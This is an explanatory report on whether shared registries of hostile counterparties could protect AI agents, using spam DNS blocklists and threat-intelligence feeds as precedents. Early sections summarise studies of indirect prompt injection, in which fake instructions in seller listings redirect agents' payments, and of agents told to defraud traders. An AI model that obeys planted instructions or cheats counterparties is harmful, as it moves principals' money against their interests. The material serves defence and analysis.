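# Spam blocklists and cybersecurity threat-intelligence sharing as precedents for AI agent registries

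## Why AI agents might share warnings, and how a shared list is judged

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions for someone, such as buying, negotiating, browsing the web or running code. A hostile-agent registry would be a shared list of counterparties (the people, companies, services or other agents that an AI agent deals with) reported to have attacked, defrauded or exploited such agents. An agent would look up a seller before paying it, much as a mail server looks up a sender's address before accepting a message. Email operators have shared lists of spam sources since 1997. Many of these are blocklists that a server queries through the Domain Name System, the internet's system for looking up names. Security teams exchange signs of attack through industry centers, government programs and common data formats. A registry for agents would raise the same questions as these older systems: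 how much of the harm it catches, how fast, how much it harms innocent parties, and who does the reporting.

### Agents that deal with strangers

AI agents already trade real goods. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, Claude agents negotiated over participants' belongings and struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000. That experiment tested how well agents bargain, and other researchers have studied what happens when the other side means harm.

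In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) built a simulated market where customers' agents chose among businesses. They planted manipulation in some of the business descriptions: invented awards, invented reviews, and text posing as system instructions. The fake instructions often led GPT-4o and two small open models to send every payment to the manipulator. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected. Newer models have since replaced most of these, so the gap between strong and weak models is probably more informative than the absolute results.

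Security researchers call the fake-instruction trick indirect prompt injection, or agent hijacking. An attacker puts instructions into material that the agent reads while working. *Protocol-Level Attacks on Agentic Commerce Platforms* (2026) describes an attack in which a listing for a payment service included a fake compliance note telling agents to send the money to the attacker's account. Several widely used commercial models complied, while others refused. The payment left valid signatures and an ordinary-looking audit trail, so the agent's operator (the person or organization that runs the agent and is responsible for it) might not learn for some time that there was anything to report.

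Agents can also defraud each other without such a trick. *BazaarBench* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) simulated a second-hand market of 100 agents, then ran copies of it for seven more simulated days with one of five models controlling 20 of the agents. Under ordinary instructions, 15.4% of those agents' agreed sales went through even though the item was missing or worse than described. When the agents were told to exploit other traders, the share rose to 33.4%. Their average weekly earnings rose from $20 to $33 per agent, and most of the increase came from selling goods they never had.

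### Why one trick can work on many agents

Thousands of AI agents may run on the same model, so wording that fools one will probably fool the others, whereas a swindler who fools one shopkeeper has learned little about the next. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) found that 12 of the 15 academic designs it examined for AI trading systems ran on the GPT-4 family, so an attack on that family would work on most of them.

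Different models share weaknesses too. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack agents running on 13 leading models. They succeeded 8,648 times, at rates from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some strategies worked in 21 of the 41 test scenarios and on models from several developers. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, helped with the analysis. Its *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* adds that attacks that worked on the more secure models tended to work on the less secure ones, but not the other way round.

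The rules helped the attackers, who could see the agent's conversation and knew exactly which action they had to provoke. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their results as an upper bound on vulnerability and make no claim about how often such attacks happen in practice. Contestants could also adapt attacks that had worked on one model for use on another, so the results may overstate how easily attacks transfer between models without that adaptation.

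Still, an attacker loses very little by failing. Overall, one in every 31 attempts in the competition succeeded, and successes kept rising roughly in line with attempts, with no sign of levelling off. Retrying the same attack can also work, because a model's output varies from run to run. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* reports an older test in which average success rose from 57% to 80% when CAISI staff tried each of five attacks 25 times instead of once. The test used an October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, long since superseded, but attackers can still retry.

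An AI agent may have no record of earlier attempts, whereas a human clerk would grow suspicious well before the twenty-fifth. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, which documents one of the main ways developers reach Claude models, describes the interface as stateless. The developer's program sends the whole conversation with each request, and the model has no other information about it. A feature now in beta stores conversations, but a stored thread expires five minutes after its last request. VentureBeat's *Anthropic says it solved the long-running AI agent problem* quotes the company as saying that, for agents that work for long stretches, "each new session begins with no memory of what came before."

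This is less true than it was. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* describes agents that save what they learn in files that an organization's other agents can read. Rakuten, a customer, credits the feature with 97% fewer first-pass errors. This is weak evidence because it comes from a testimonial in a product announcement, though some reduction is believable. But the announcement describes memory that belongs to one organization. If a seller cheats one company's agent, another company's agent could meet that seller the next day without knowing about it. A shared registry would give both agents access to a record of what happened.

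Developers try to fix their models' weaknesses to hijacking, and the competition's organizers gave each participating laboratory the attacks on its own models. But these repairs offer limited protection. In the 2024 test, the strongest previously known attack worked on the upgraded Claude 11% of the time, while attacks that CAISI and its British counterpart then wrote for that model worked 81% of the time. Nor can any repair to a buyer's model let it detect that a seller has no phone to ship. For that, the buyer needs someone's record of the seller's earlier dealings, so this is where the case for a registry is strongest. The case is weaker for hijacking because a registry lists parties, and an attacker who can return under a new name can reuse the same attack. Much therefore depends on what counts as the same agent.

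### A hostile-agent registry and an agent directory

Many of the systems that engineers now call agent registries are agent directories, which are lists of agents with their names, keys or abilities. *Evolution of AI Agent Registry Solutions* (2025) compares five approaches, from a central catalog of tools to a managed directory for companies. In one of them, the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), each agent's owner publishes an "agent card" that describes what the agent does and where to reach it. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) calls these cards "fundamentally self-claims", and a swindler can publish one that looks flawless.

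According to *AgentValve* (2026), ERC-8004, a proposed standard for agent registries on the Ethereum blockchain, has separate registries for identities, feedback about agents and requests to verify their work. *Web3 x AI Agents* (2025), since updated, counts 530,266 identities registered up to 1 September 2026. Each entry proves that somebody created an identity, but not who created it or whether the agent behind it does anything.

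The two kinds of list also differ in what a missing name means. An agent missing from a directory is unknown, while a seller missing from a hostile-agent registry may be honest, new, or a cheat whose victims never reported it, so an agent should not assume that an unlisted seller is safe. A directory can supply the stable names that a registry needs for its entries. In *Achieving a Secure AI Agent Ecosystem*, the report of an expert workshop, Nichols, Nevo and Greaves (2025) call for identity tracking as well as reputation systems, risk scores and the sharing of AI-specific threat information.

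### How to judge a shared list

Coverage is the share of all hostile parties, or of all attacks, that a list accounts for. If 50 sellers cheat agents and the list names 30 of them, its coverage is 60%. The figure can be different when counting attacks, because those 30 sellers may be the most active and account for 90% of the frauds.

Freshness is how soon a list adds a hostile identifier and how soon it removes one that is no longer hostile. If a seller starts cheating at nine and is listed at noon, its customers go unwarned for three hours. If a swindler abandons a listed web address and a bakery later buys it, the listing harms the bakery until someone removes it. Delays can be long even among professionals. Threat-intelligence feeds list indicators, which are observable signs of an attack, such as an address or a file's hash. *A different cup of TI?* (2020) compared two vendors' paid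 feeds and found that the few indicators in both reached the slower feed a month after the faster one, on average.

The false-positive rate is the share of all innocent parties in a market that a list wrongly includes. If a market has 2,000 honest sellers and the list includes two of them, the rate is 0.1%. People often confuse this rate with precision, which is the share of the list's entries that are really hostile. If 30 of 40 entries are cheats, precision is 75%.

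Free-riding means using a shared list without contributing reports or money to it. If agents from ten companies consult a registry but only three of the companies ever report a fraud, the other seven are free-riding. The registry then misses frauds that only those seven have seen, and receives reports of other frauds later than it would if all ten reported. Nichols and colleagues anticipated this problem for attacks on AI systems, where they found "little incentive and no requirement to report".

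Threat-intelligence researchers use similar measures, though not always under the same names. *Reading the Tea Leaves* (Li, Dunn and colleagues, 2019) defines formal metrics for comparing feeds. *Sharing Cyber Threat Intelligence* (Jin, Kim and colleagues) evaluates shared data by volume, timeliness, coverage and quality. *Evaluating Cyber Threat Intelligence* (Ali, Hwang and Lin, 2025) also measures "completeness", which sounds like coverage but means how much detail a source gives about each threat.

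### When hostile parties are rare

Suppose a market has 1,000,000 counterparties, of which 1,000 are hostile, and a registry lists 60% of the hostile ones and 0.1% of the innocent ones. The registry then has 600 correct entries and 999 wrong ones (0.1% of 999,000). Its precision, the share of entries that are correct, is 600 out of 1,599, or about 38%. Most entries are wrong despite the low error rate for innocent parties, because innocent parties far outnumber hostile ones.

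In general, if *h* is the hostile share of the market, *c* the coverage and *f* the false-positive rate, then

precision = *c·h* / (*c·h* + *f*·(1 − *h*)).

The table holds coverage at 60% and the false-positive rate at 0.1%, and changes only the number of hostile parties.

| Hostile parties per million | Correct entries | Wrong entries | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60 | 1,000 | 6% |
| 1,000 | 600 | 999 | 38% |
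| 10,000 | 6,000 | 990 | 86% |

So a list's precision in one market is a poor guide to its precision in another, even if the same people run it in the same way. To reach 90% precision in the middle row without losing coverage, the registry could list only about 67 innocent parties, or one in every 15,000.

Whether 38% is tolerable differs for buyers and wrongly listed sellers. A buyer's agent that obeys the list avoids 60% of the cheats and gives up one honest seller in a thousand, which it would hardly notice. Each of the 999 wrongly listed honest sellers loses the business of every agent that uses the list. An agent's response to a match also matters. Asking a human to approve the payment is mild and sensible at 38%, but automatic refusal is much harder to defend.

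### Why the measures pull against each other

Forrester's *How To Measure The Effectiveness And Value Of Threat Intelligence*, an analyst firm's guide, calls some metrics "naturally antagonistic". The example above shows how improving one can worsen another. Suppose the registry got its 600 correct and 999 wrong entries by listing a party on a single report, and now waits for a second report from a different source. Assume that two thirds of the listed cheats and one tenth of the wrongly accused draw a second report. The list shrinks to 400 correct entries and about 100 wrong ones. Precision rises to 80% and the false-positive rate falls to 0.01%, but coverage drops from 60% to 40%, and every cheat on the new list traded freely between the first report and the second.

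One report may be weaker evidence than the example assumes. In *BazaarBench*, 15.4% of sales went wrong when the agents had ordinary instructions and nobody told them to cheat. Suppose both of its shares apply to the market of a million, each counterparty makes one sale, every wronged buyer reports it, and one report is enough to add a counterparty to the registry. The registry would then hold 334 hostile parties and about 154,000 innocent ones, a precision of 0.2%. The sellers in the paper are simulated, and agents in real markets may well be more careful. Yet a botched order and a fraud can look identical to the buyer. Hidden payment instructions in a seller's listing are far better evidence, because an honest seller has no reason to write them, so a registry could reasonably act faster on some kinds of report than on others.

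Some reports will be lies. In *Magentic Marketplace*, the stronger of the two fake-instruction attacks consisted largely of false warnings that one rival restaurant had closed after a contamination scare and that others were under investigation for fraud. A registry that listed an agent after a single report would give the same liar a more effective way to harm rivals. Requiring a second report helps only if it must come from someone else. According to *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026), reviewers in ERC-8004's feedback registry need no deposit, registration or earlier dealings with the agent under review, and one person can open any number of accounts. *AgentValve* puts the median fee for a feedback entry on Ethereum at $0.055.

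Deciding when to remove entries involves the same conflict. If entries expire after a day, the bakery with the second-hand web address soon gets its customers back, but a cheat can also return after a day. Entries that last a year keep both the cheat and the bakery out for that long.

People who use threat intelligence have found ways to work with these conflicts. *A different cup of TI?* reports interviews with 14 security professionals who paid for feeds. They were not very worried about poor coverage and wanted to save their analysts' time. An analyst can look at a doubtful entry and ignore it, but an agent that automatically refuses every listed party has no one to do this, so it immediately refuses anyone listed by mistake.

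## How DNS-based email blocklists work

A mail server has to accept or refuse each message within moments, usually without human supervision, so it needs a quick, automatic way to check a blocklist. Most lists now use a method that developed from a much cruder one.

### From a routing feed to a lookup

In 1997 the internet engineers Dave Rand and Paul Vixie started to list the IP addresses (the numerical addresses of machines on the internet) that had sent them spam or done other things they objected to. According to *DNS Blacklists and Whitelists* (Levine, 2010), they first distributed the list as a feed over the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP), which routers use to exchange information about where to send traffic. A network that used the feed sent all traffic addressed to a listed machine into a dead end, or black hole, so no connection with that machine could succeed. The list became known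 as the Realtime Blackhole List (RBL).

The list's criteria were narrow. In July 1997 a network operator suggested adding Eugene Kashpureff, who had been injecting false data into the Domain Name System (DNS). Vixie (1997), in *what's up, AlterNIC?*, refused because the list was only for people who persisted in sending or relaying unsolicited mail, though he thought Kashpureff's offence was perhaps worse than spamming. A listed machine, however, lost all contact with the networks that used the feed. The list also carried legal risk. Bush (1997), in *BGP blackholing spam*, told other operators that they would have to indemnify Vixie before taking the feed, and urged them to send him donations.

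According to *History Question* (Vixie, 2008), Eric Ziegast, who worked for Vixie's company, disliked refusing all traffic from the listed networks when refusing only their email would be enough. On 3 October 1997, he converted the routing file into a DNS zone, a set of records under one domain name, and wrote a four-line rule that made the company's mail server look up each sender there.

The DNS version quickly overtook the routing feed. Many network managers wanted to block spam but were unwilling to let an outsider's feed into their routers, whereas every mail server already used the DNS to look up where to deliver mail. Anyone with a domain name could also publish a competing list. *Overview of Best Email DNS-Based List (DNSBL) Operational Practices* (Lewis and Sergeant, 2012) reports that there were more than 700 public lists by then.

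### One query, step by step

Levine's document is also known as RFC 5782, after its number in the series in which engineers publish internet protocols and advice. Its example is a list at bad.example.com and a sender at the address 192.0.2.99. The lookup goes as follows:

1. The receiving server takes the sender's address, 192.0.2.99, from the connection.
2. It reverses the order of the four numbers and appends the list's zone, which gives 99.2.0.192.bad.example.com.
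3. It looks up that name in the DNS, as a browser would look up a website.
4. If the address is on the list, the reply contains an "A record", usually 127.0.0.2. If it is not, the reply is that no such name exists.
5. The server can also fetch a text record with the reason for the listing, often with a link to more detail. Many servers copy this text into the error message that the sender receives.

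The lookup uses the connecting machine's IP address because the name in a message's "From" line doesn't reliably show who sent it. In most spam that name is forged, according to Spamhaus' *Frequently asked questions*.

Step 2 reverses the IP address because IP addresses run from general to specific, while domain names run from specific to general. Once the numbers are reversed, a single wildcard entry, *.2.0.192.bad.example.com, covers all 256 addresses that begin with 192.0.2. A list of domain names needs no reversal, so the entry for invalid.edu on a list at doms.example.net is invalid.edu.doms.example.net.

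An A record normally holds a machine's address, but in a blocklist it holds a code. The codes should all come from 127.0.0.0/8 (every address that begins with 127) because that range is reserved for traffic a computer sends to itself. If a badly written program tries to connect to 127.0.0.2, the traffic never leaves the machine.

The last number can also show the kind of entry. If 2 stands for open relays (mail servers that pass on messages for anyone) and 4 for machines infected with malware, an address with both problems gets 127.0.0.6. Levine notes that most mail servers ignore these distinctions and treat any A record as a listing. This practice has caused considerable trouble.

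The list's operator also learns about its users from their queries. Servers usually send one for every incoming message, so the operator can estimate from its logs how much mail an address sends. If a registry of hostile agents worked this way, its operator could learn which sellers agents were about to deal with.

### Caching and freshness

A mail server's local DNS server stores each answer from a blocklist and reuses it when the same sender returns, so not every message requires a new query across the internet. The list's operator sets how long an answer can be stored, a period called the time to live (TTL). Levine recommends matching the TTL to how quickly the list changes. Several days may be fine for a list of the addresses that internet providers assign to dial-up customers, but a list of machines recently caught sending spam may change every few minutes.

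According to Spamhaus' *DNSBL Access Comparison Table*, new listings take between 1 and 15 minutes to reach the organization's free lists, and mail servers can cache each answer for 60 seconds (the TTL). If a server caches a "not listed" answer just before the update arrives, it could accept spam from that address for up to 16 minutes after Spamhaus decided to list it. Caching also prolongs mistaken listings, because a server may keep refusing an address for up to a minute after its removal.

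Spamhaus's newer query service adds listings in real time and has a TTL of one second. Mail servers get more current answers, but they send more queries, which requires more computing capacity. A server that receives a message every second from one address would send about 60 queries a minute, up from one.

Large users often download the whole list and query their own copy, which is as old as the last download. SURBL, which lists web domains that appear in spam, updates its data more than 240 times a day, or about every six minutes, according to its *Usage Policy*. These figures don't include the time it takes to notice a spammer.

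### Different lists make different claims

The Spamhaus Project is a non-profit that says it was founded in London in 1998 and is now based in Andorra. It also says its data protects 4.5 billion users, a figure that would be hard for outsiders to check. Its main lists of IP addresses differ in what it means for an address to be listed. The launch dates come from Spamhaus' *Protecting users since 1998*.

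| List | Launched | What an entry means | Who or what adds it | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spamhaus Blocklist (SBL) | 2001 | The address is a source of spam, or belongs to a spam operation or its hosting | Human investigators | 127.0.0.2 |
| Exploits Blocklist (XBL) | 2004 | The machine is infected or under someone else's control | Automated tools | 127.0.0.4 |
| Policy Blocklist (PBL) | 2007 | The address should not send email directly to other networks | Network owners, or Spamhaus | 127.0.0.10 or 127.0.0.11 |
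| Combined Spam Sources (CSS), part of the SBL | 2009 | The address has been seen sending spam | Automated tools | 127.0.0.3 |

An SBL entry comes close to an accusation of wrongdoing. An address on the XBL usually belongs to a victim, such as someone whose home computer is sending spam without their knowledge. A PBL entry doesn't imply wrongdoing. Internet providers add their own broadband customers' addresses to the PBL because those customers should send mail through the provider's server, and a home computer that contacts other mail servers directly is probably infected.

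One query to a combined zone called Zen checks all these lists, and the code shows which of them contains the address. Ignoring the code can do real damage. Spamhaus warns website owners not to block visitors whose addresses are on the PBL, since they would lose many legitimate users. A hostile-agent registry would need similar distinctions, because a seller whose agent has been hijacked deserves different treatment from a seller that never had the goods it offered.

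Spamhaus also lists domain names. *DNS Blocklist Basics* (Stith, 2020) describes one of these lists, which contains every domain registered in the past 24 hours because criminals register new domains and use them at once. Many of these domains must belong to innocent people, so an entry is better read as a reason for caution than as proof of abuse.

The SBL relies on Spamhaus's definition of spam as email that is both unsolicited and bulk. A job application is unsolicited, and a newsletter that people signed up for is bulk, but neither is spam. The definition doesn't depend on content, so an honest charity appeal is spam if it goes to thousands of people who never agreed to receive it, while a fraudulent letter to one person isn't. Bulk email sent without the recipients' consent is spam whether or not it complies with the US law on commercial email.

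This definition makes evidence easy to gather. Blocklist operators maintain "spamtraps", which are addresses that they have never given to anyone. According to an article on CircleID, mail to such an address is necessarily unsolicited and presumably bulk, so no one has to judge its content. Many large mailbox providers, according to the same article, in practice define spam as mail that their users complain about. These providers avoid arguments with senders over who gave permission, but they depend on users' judgment. A registry that relied on buyers' complaints would similarly depend on buyers' judgment. It could send test agents to read sellers' listings and detect hidden payment instructions, but it couldn't catch a seller who never ships unless someone placed an order.

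### Rejecting, scoring and allowing

The receiving server's administrator chooses which blocklists to consult and what to do about a match. The server can reject the message as soon as the sender connects, before its contents arrive. This uses few resources, and a wrongly blocked sender gets an error message. Alternatively, the server can accept the message and treat the listing as one piece of evidence among several. For instance, if a filter classifies messages as spam at five points, a listing might add three and a suspicious link two. However, the recipient may never see a message that ends up in a spam folder, and the sender may not know it was filtered.

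Scoring also lets an administrator account for differences between lists. The rule file *20 dnsbl tests* in SpamAssassin, a free spam filter, has separate tests for the SBL, XBL and PBL. It applies the XBL and PBL tests only to the machine that handed the message to the recipient's network. A PBL address earlier in the message's route is normal, since most people send mail from home through a provider.

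A DNS allowlist has the same structure as a blocklist, but a match counts in the sender's favor. Levine describes a common arrangement in which a server checks its lists in order, rejects the connection at the first blocklist match, accepts it at the first allowlist match, and accepts it if no list contains the address. An administrator who puts the allowlist first therefore protects the senders on it from blocklist errors.

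The largest such list is probably dnswl.org, whose page *Avoid wrongly sending good emails to the spam folder* claims over 600,000 entries, graded by level of trust. Mail server owners manage nearly a fifth of the entries. The data changes slowly because good reputations take time to build, so downloading it once or twice an hour is usually enough, according to *How to subscribe*.

Lewis and Sergeant argue that the people who run a list publish an opinion, and that administrators who act on it are responsible for the consequences because they were free to ignore it. This holds when administrators do choose their lists, and it explains why a list can have strict criteria without imposing them on anyone. But many administrators simply keep whatever lists their software came with.

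### Rules for running a list

RFC 6471, by Lewis and Sergeant, sets out good practice for running a blocklist. It represents the consensus of a research group on spam and has no legal force, so the main sanction against a bad operator is that users leave. It lets operators list whatever they like, provided that they publish their criteria and follow them. It even allows "spite listings" of people who have insulted the operator, if the policy discloses them. Operators must also state how aggressive they are, for example whether they list a whole range of addresses because of abuse from a few. They should record why they made each entry, though they may withhold details that would help spammers find spam traps.

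Listings should normally expire, after a period that depends on how the list detects abuse. An automated list that detects spam within minutes can drop entries quickly, because it will relist any machine that starts spamming again. Entries for known criminals' domains may last much longer, and people should periodically review any entry made by hand. Experience suggests that the error rate of some automated lists rises with the time since the last detection.

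Anyone on a list should have a private way to ask for removal. The operator should reply within two days and must reply within seven. If the listed party meets the published conditions, the operator should remove it just as promptly. Operators must not charge for removal, because a fee looks too much like extortion.

For fast automated lists, Lewis and Sergeant recommend removal with no questions asked. The listed party fills in a form and the entry disappears, with limits on how often anyone can do this. Wrongly listed senders can get their mail delivered again at once, and a spammer gains only the short time until the next detection. This policy would suit a registry of fraudulent sellers badly. A blocklist can catch a returning spammer with a spam trap, but a registry that relies on buyers' reports would usually not detect a returning seller until someone else had been defrauded.

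### Lists that close and block everything

ORDB was a popular list of open relays that shut down on 18 December 2006. Many mail servers kept querying it, which did little harm while the queries timed out. On 25 March 2008, ORDB's servers began to answer every query as if the address were listed. Siles (2008) reports in *ORDB.org blocklisting all IP addresses* that every mail server still using the list immediately began to refuse all incoming email. In his example, a mail server rejected email from one of Google's servers and returned an error message with an instruction for the recipient's administrator to remove ORDB from the configuration, but the message went to the sender.

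The next day Aarnio, a postmaster of the Linux kernel's mailing list, counted about a dozen recipient domains that were bouncing the list's messages because of ORDB (*emails in jeopardy*, 2008). Siles noted that many spam filters used ORDB by default, so some of the affected administrators may never have chosen it.

This takes one wildcard record, which matches every name in the zone. Siles could not say why ORDB's operators added it, but people who close a list have an obvious motive, because mail servers keep querying it. In an undated thread on NANOG, a mailing list for North American network operators, Vixie complained that servers were still querying the RBL's old domain years after its retirement, whatever he tried. Another participant found that one mail program still used that domain by default.

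Vixie asked whether he should add a wildcard to make them stop. One reply objected that this would hurt "distant innocents" rather than the people with the outdated settings. Others thought that a total loss of mail would soon get an administrator's attention and that seven or eight years was enough warning. John Levine, who knew someone who had tried it, said it had not worked as well as one might hope. His evidence is secondhand, but it weakens the only real argument for adding the wildcard.

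A defunct blocklist can end up reporting every address as listed. Some operators have done this deliberately. Jon Lewis (2003), in *relays.osirusoft.com*, describes how the list at that domain closed after weeks under attack, with a wildcard record that matched every query and a text record asking people to stop using the list. It can also happen without the operator's involvement. When the domain of a list called Webiron expired in 2020, the registrar's holding page came with a wildcard record, so the list appeared to contain the whole internet, according to Spam Resource's *Dead DNSBLs* (2020). SANS ISC, a security monitoring center, reported that a company that had received the old IP addresses of another defunct list, blackholes.us, grew tired of the queries and answered "listed" to all of them.

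RFC 6471 requires blocklist operators to announce a closure, preferably at least a month ahead, and forbids them from listing the entire internet. It recommends pointing the zone at name servers that don't exist, so that queries fail slowly and attentive administrators notice the delay. Operators should also keep the domain registered indefinitely so that a later owner can't set up a wildcard record, which would make every address appear listed.

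Users can check whether a blocklist still works with two test queries. A working list always contains 127.0.0.2 and never contains 127.0.0.1. If a server finds neither address, or both, the list is dead and the server should stop using it, as another article on CircleID explains. This quick check would have detected ORDB's failure. Software for AI agents could run the same check on a registry, which would need two permanent entries for fictitious agents, one always reported as bad and the other always reported as good.

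### Who pays

Donations supported the RBL at first, but MAPS, the company that Vixie and Rand set up to run it, later ended free access. Jon Lewis recalls that MAPS first postponed the cutoff because of a public outcry, then made it without warning, and that mail slowed down while servers waited for replies that never came. By 2009 the RBL was a commercial service of the security company Trend Micro (Vixie, 2009, *Global Blackhole Service*).

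Spamhaus's current terms allow free queries for non-commercial use by small and medium-sized organizations. Internet providers, spam-filter companies and other heavy users need a subscription from a separate company, Spamhaus Technology. SURBL similarly offers free queries to organizations that have fewer than 1,000 users or scan fewer than 250,000 messages a day, and its paid feed supports the project. These fees limit free-riding on the lists' funding, but paying for a list doesn't supply it with spam reports.

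To charge heavy users, an operator has to know who they are. Public DNS resolvers, such as Google's and Cloudflare's, make this difficult because they send queries on behalf of many people. Spamhaus sees the resolver's address, so it can't tell many small users from one large one. It now refuses such queries unless the resolver passes on information about the network they came from. Spamhaus extended the refusals to Microsoft's network from 9 April 2025 because the default machine names there don't identify the customer. Spamhaus' *Querying the free DNSBLs via Oracle?* announced the same for Oracle's network from 15 April 2026. Affected customers can register for a free key, which lets Spamhaus count their queries.

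When Spamhaus refuses a query, it returns the error code 127.255.255.254 as an A record. Under Levine's specification, mail servers should treat any A record as a listing, so a server that follows it exactly will reject all its incoming mail, as ORDB's remaining users did. Spamhaus reasonably regards software that cannot tell its error codes from listings as out of date, but the small organizations that qualify for free use are probably the least likely to have updated theirs. Spamhaus advises them to remove the old settings before they register for a key, because otherwise their own server may reject the email that confirms the new account.

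## What spam blocklists caught, missed and wrongly blocked

To measure how well a blocklist works, researchers need another way to identify spam. The main studies date from 2006 to 2008, when most spam came from botnets, networks of infected computers that one person controls remotely. Some used spam traps and others used a spam filter, and the choice affected which errors they could find.

### What spam traps revealed

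Researchers can treat everything sent to a spam trap as spam. In March 2007, Ramachandran, Feamster and Vempala, in *Filtering Spam with Behavioral Blacklisting*, ran two large traps and checked whether each sender was on Spamhaus or SpamCop, another popular list, as its mail arrived. The table shows how much of the spam came from addresses on neither list.

| | Trap 1 | Trap 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Spam messages received | 384,521 | 172,143 |
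| From addresses unlisted on arrival | 35% | 10% |
| From addresses still unlisted a month later | 20% | 8.5% |

The share of spam that the same two lists missed was more than three times as large at one trap as at the other, so a single trap is a poor guide to coverage. At the second trap, about 85% of the spam that the lists missed on arrival came from addresses that were still unlisted a month later.

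Spam traps can't measure false positives because they receive no legitimate mail. The same researchers studied mail to real people using the records of a company that ran email for hundreds of domains. Its filters, which included several blocklists, had accepted mail from about 5.1 million senders. Spamhaus listed only 2% of those senders during the following month, while the company estimated that 15% of the mail it accepted was later reported as spam. The researchers took this gap as evidence that the lists remained incomplete. But the 2% counts senders and the 15% counts messages, so a few senders of large volumes of spam could explain part of the difference.

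*Can DNS-Based Blacklists Keep Up with Bots?* (Ramachandran, Dagon and Feamster, 2006) examined how quickly Spamhaus listed computers already known to be infected with Bobax, a program built to send spam. According to a later study, *Shades of Grey* (Sinha, Bailey and Jahanian), a large fraction of them were not on the list. *Can DNS Blacklists keep up with Bots*, a 2007 blog post about the 2006 paper, says that only 5% of one group of bots were listed, but does not make clear which group.

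Results in notes from a talk at a NANOG (2006) meeting seem far more favorable. When spam from Bobax machines arrived, 90–95% of the machines were on at least one of eight lists. The results may be compatible, because eight lists have more chances to catch a machine than one does, and a machine whose spam has reached a researcher has probably sent some to other people too. A blocklist has no evidence against an infected machine that hasn't yet sent anything. According to the talk, spammers who briefly took over other networks' addresses appeared on fewer lists than the Bobax machines did.

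### How long a listing took

Ramachandran, Feamster and Vempala measured the delay in listing using addresses that were unlisted when they first sent spam in March 2007 and that Spamhaus listed in April. Most stayed unlisted for about two weeks. Listing took more than 30 days for 10–15% of the addresses that had sent mail to the traps and almost 20% of those that had sent mail to the email company.

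These delays are probably longer than Spamhaus's delays overall. The blocklist data began on 1 April, so the sample apparently missed any address that sent spam on 2 March and was listed the next day. Still, some confirmed spammers in the study had weeks to operate. One reason is that many lists waited for several reports before listing an address, and some had a person check the reports.

Even an instant listing would have come too late for some spam. The data covered 33 million spam messages sent to more than 115 domains that month. On any given day, about 10% of the addresses sending spam had never appeared in the data before, so a blocklist could not have identified them from past behavior.

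Spammers also spread their mail thinly. A botnet with thousands of machines can send a lot of spam while each machine sends very little to any one domain, so no single recipient has much reason to report that machine. But a machine that sends a few messages to each of many domains looks more suspicious to someone who can see the mail sent to all of those domains. About half of the spam came from the busiest 15% of addresses, which each targeted at least two domains.

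Ramachandran and colleagues built SpamTracker to use this pattern. It grouped senders by the set of domains they wrote to, then judged a new address by whether its targets resembled those of known spammers. It identified many spammers before any blocklist did, though the researchers could not confirm from their data that it reliably distinguished spammers from legitimate senders. Buyers' agents could pool their records in a similar way. If a seller cheats each company once, each may assume it was bad luck, and the dishonesty may become clear only when someone compares their reports.

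### Using a spam filter as the judge

For about ten days in June 2008, Sinha, Bailey and Jahanian recorded the email, both wanted and unwanted, entering an academic network of more than 7,000 machines. They collected 1,074,508 delivered messages and counted as spam any that the SpamAssassin filter scored above five points, which was about 80% of the total. They then compared these classifications with four blocklists.

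| List | Spam missed | Legitimate messages flagged | Legitimate senders flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| NJABL | 98.4% | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| SORBS | 64.8% | 9.5% | 26.9% |
| SpamCop | 34.9% | 2.3% | 13.6% |
| Spamhaus (Zen) | 36.3% | 0.6% | 5.2% |

NJABL rarely flagged legitimate mail, but it caught almost no spam. Every list had a higher error rate by sender than by message. The ten busiest sources sent 80% of the legitimate mail, so a list that did not flag those ten could wrongly flag many small senders and still have a low error rate by message.

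Together, SORBS, SpamCop and Spamhaus flagged about 79% of spam, compared with 65% for the best of the three alone. However, they mostly flagged different legitimate messages, so their mistakes added up. Based on the overlaps that Sinha and colleagues report, a server that rejected every message matched by any of the three would have refused about 11% of legitimate mail. Coverage could also differ greatly between lists. SDSC (2007), a supercomputing center in San Diego, looked up 146,365 addresses and found 75% of them on Spamhaus's combined list but only 59% on SORBS.

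A false-positive rate of 0.6% was also easier to accept because so much mail was spam. If 80% of mail was spam, only about two of every 1,000 messages that Spamhaus flagged would have been legitimate. In a market with very few hostile parties, most of the parties blocked at the same error rates would be honest.

SpamAssassin's own mistakes affect all these figures. When the researchers tested it on four hand-sorted mailboxes, it wrongly flagged about 0.5% of legitimate messages and missed about 5% of spam. If it missed 5% across the whole network, roughly 45,000 of the 215,000 messages it passed as legitimate were really spam. The study would count it as a false positive if a blocklist correctly flagged one of them. Agreement among the blocklists about these disputed messages would suggest that SpamAssassin was wrong, but Sinha and colleagues found that the lists rarely agreed.

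There may also have been an error in the opposite direction. SpamAssassin can add points when a sender is on a blocklist, and the researchers say they used its default configuration with two extra tests. They don't mention turning the blocklist tests off. If those tests were on, a listing could push a message over the spam threshold and so make the blocklist appear correct. Spam from an unlisted sender would get no such points, so it would be more likely to pass as legitimate and not count as a miss.

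One result fits this suspicion. When the researchers raised the threshold for spam from 5.0 to 5.5 points, Spamhaus's false-positive rate rose from 0.6% to 4.0% of messages, and SpamCop's from 2.3% to 5.7%, although the lists had not changed. Evidently, many messages from listed senders had scored just over five points, so under the higher threshold they no longer counted as spam and became false positives.

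The study also suggests that the lists missed so much because most unlisted addresses sent the network little spam and were active there only briefly. Of 67,442 outside addresses that sent spam and appeared on no list, only 100 sent the network 20 or more spam messages. Most were seen there for only one second, though the paper gives the share as both 80% and 90%. Such senders are hard to detect from any one place, and a spammer may have no further use for an address there by the time a list adds it.

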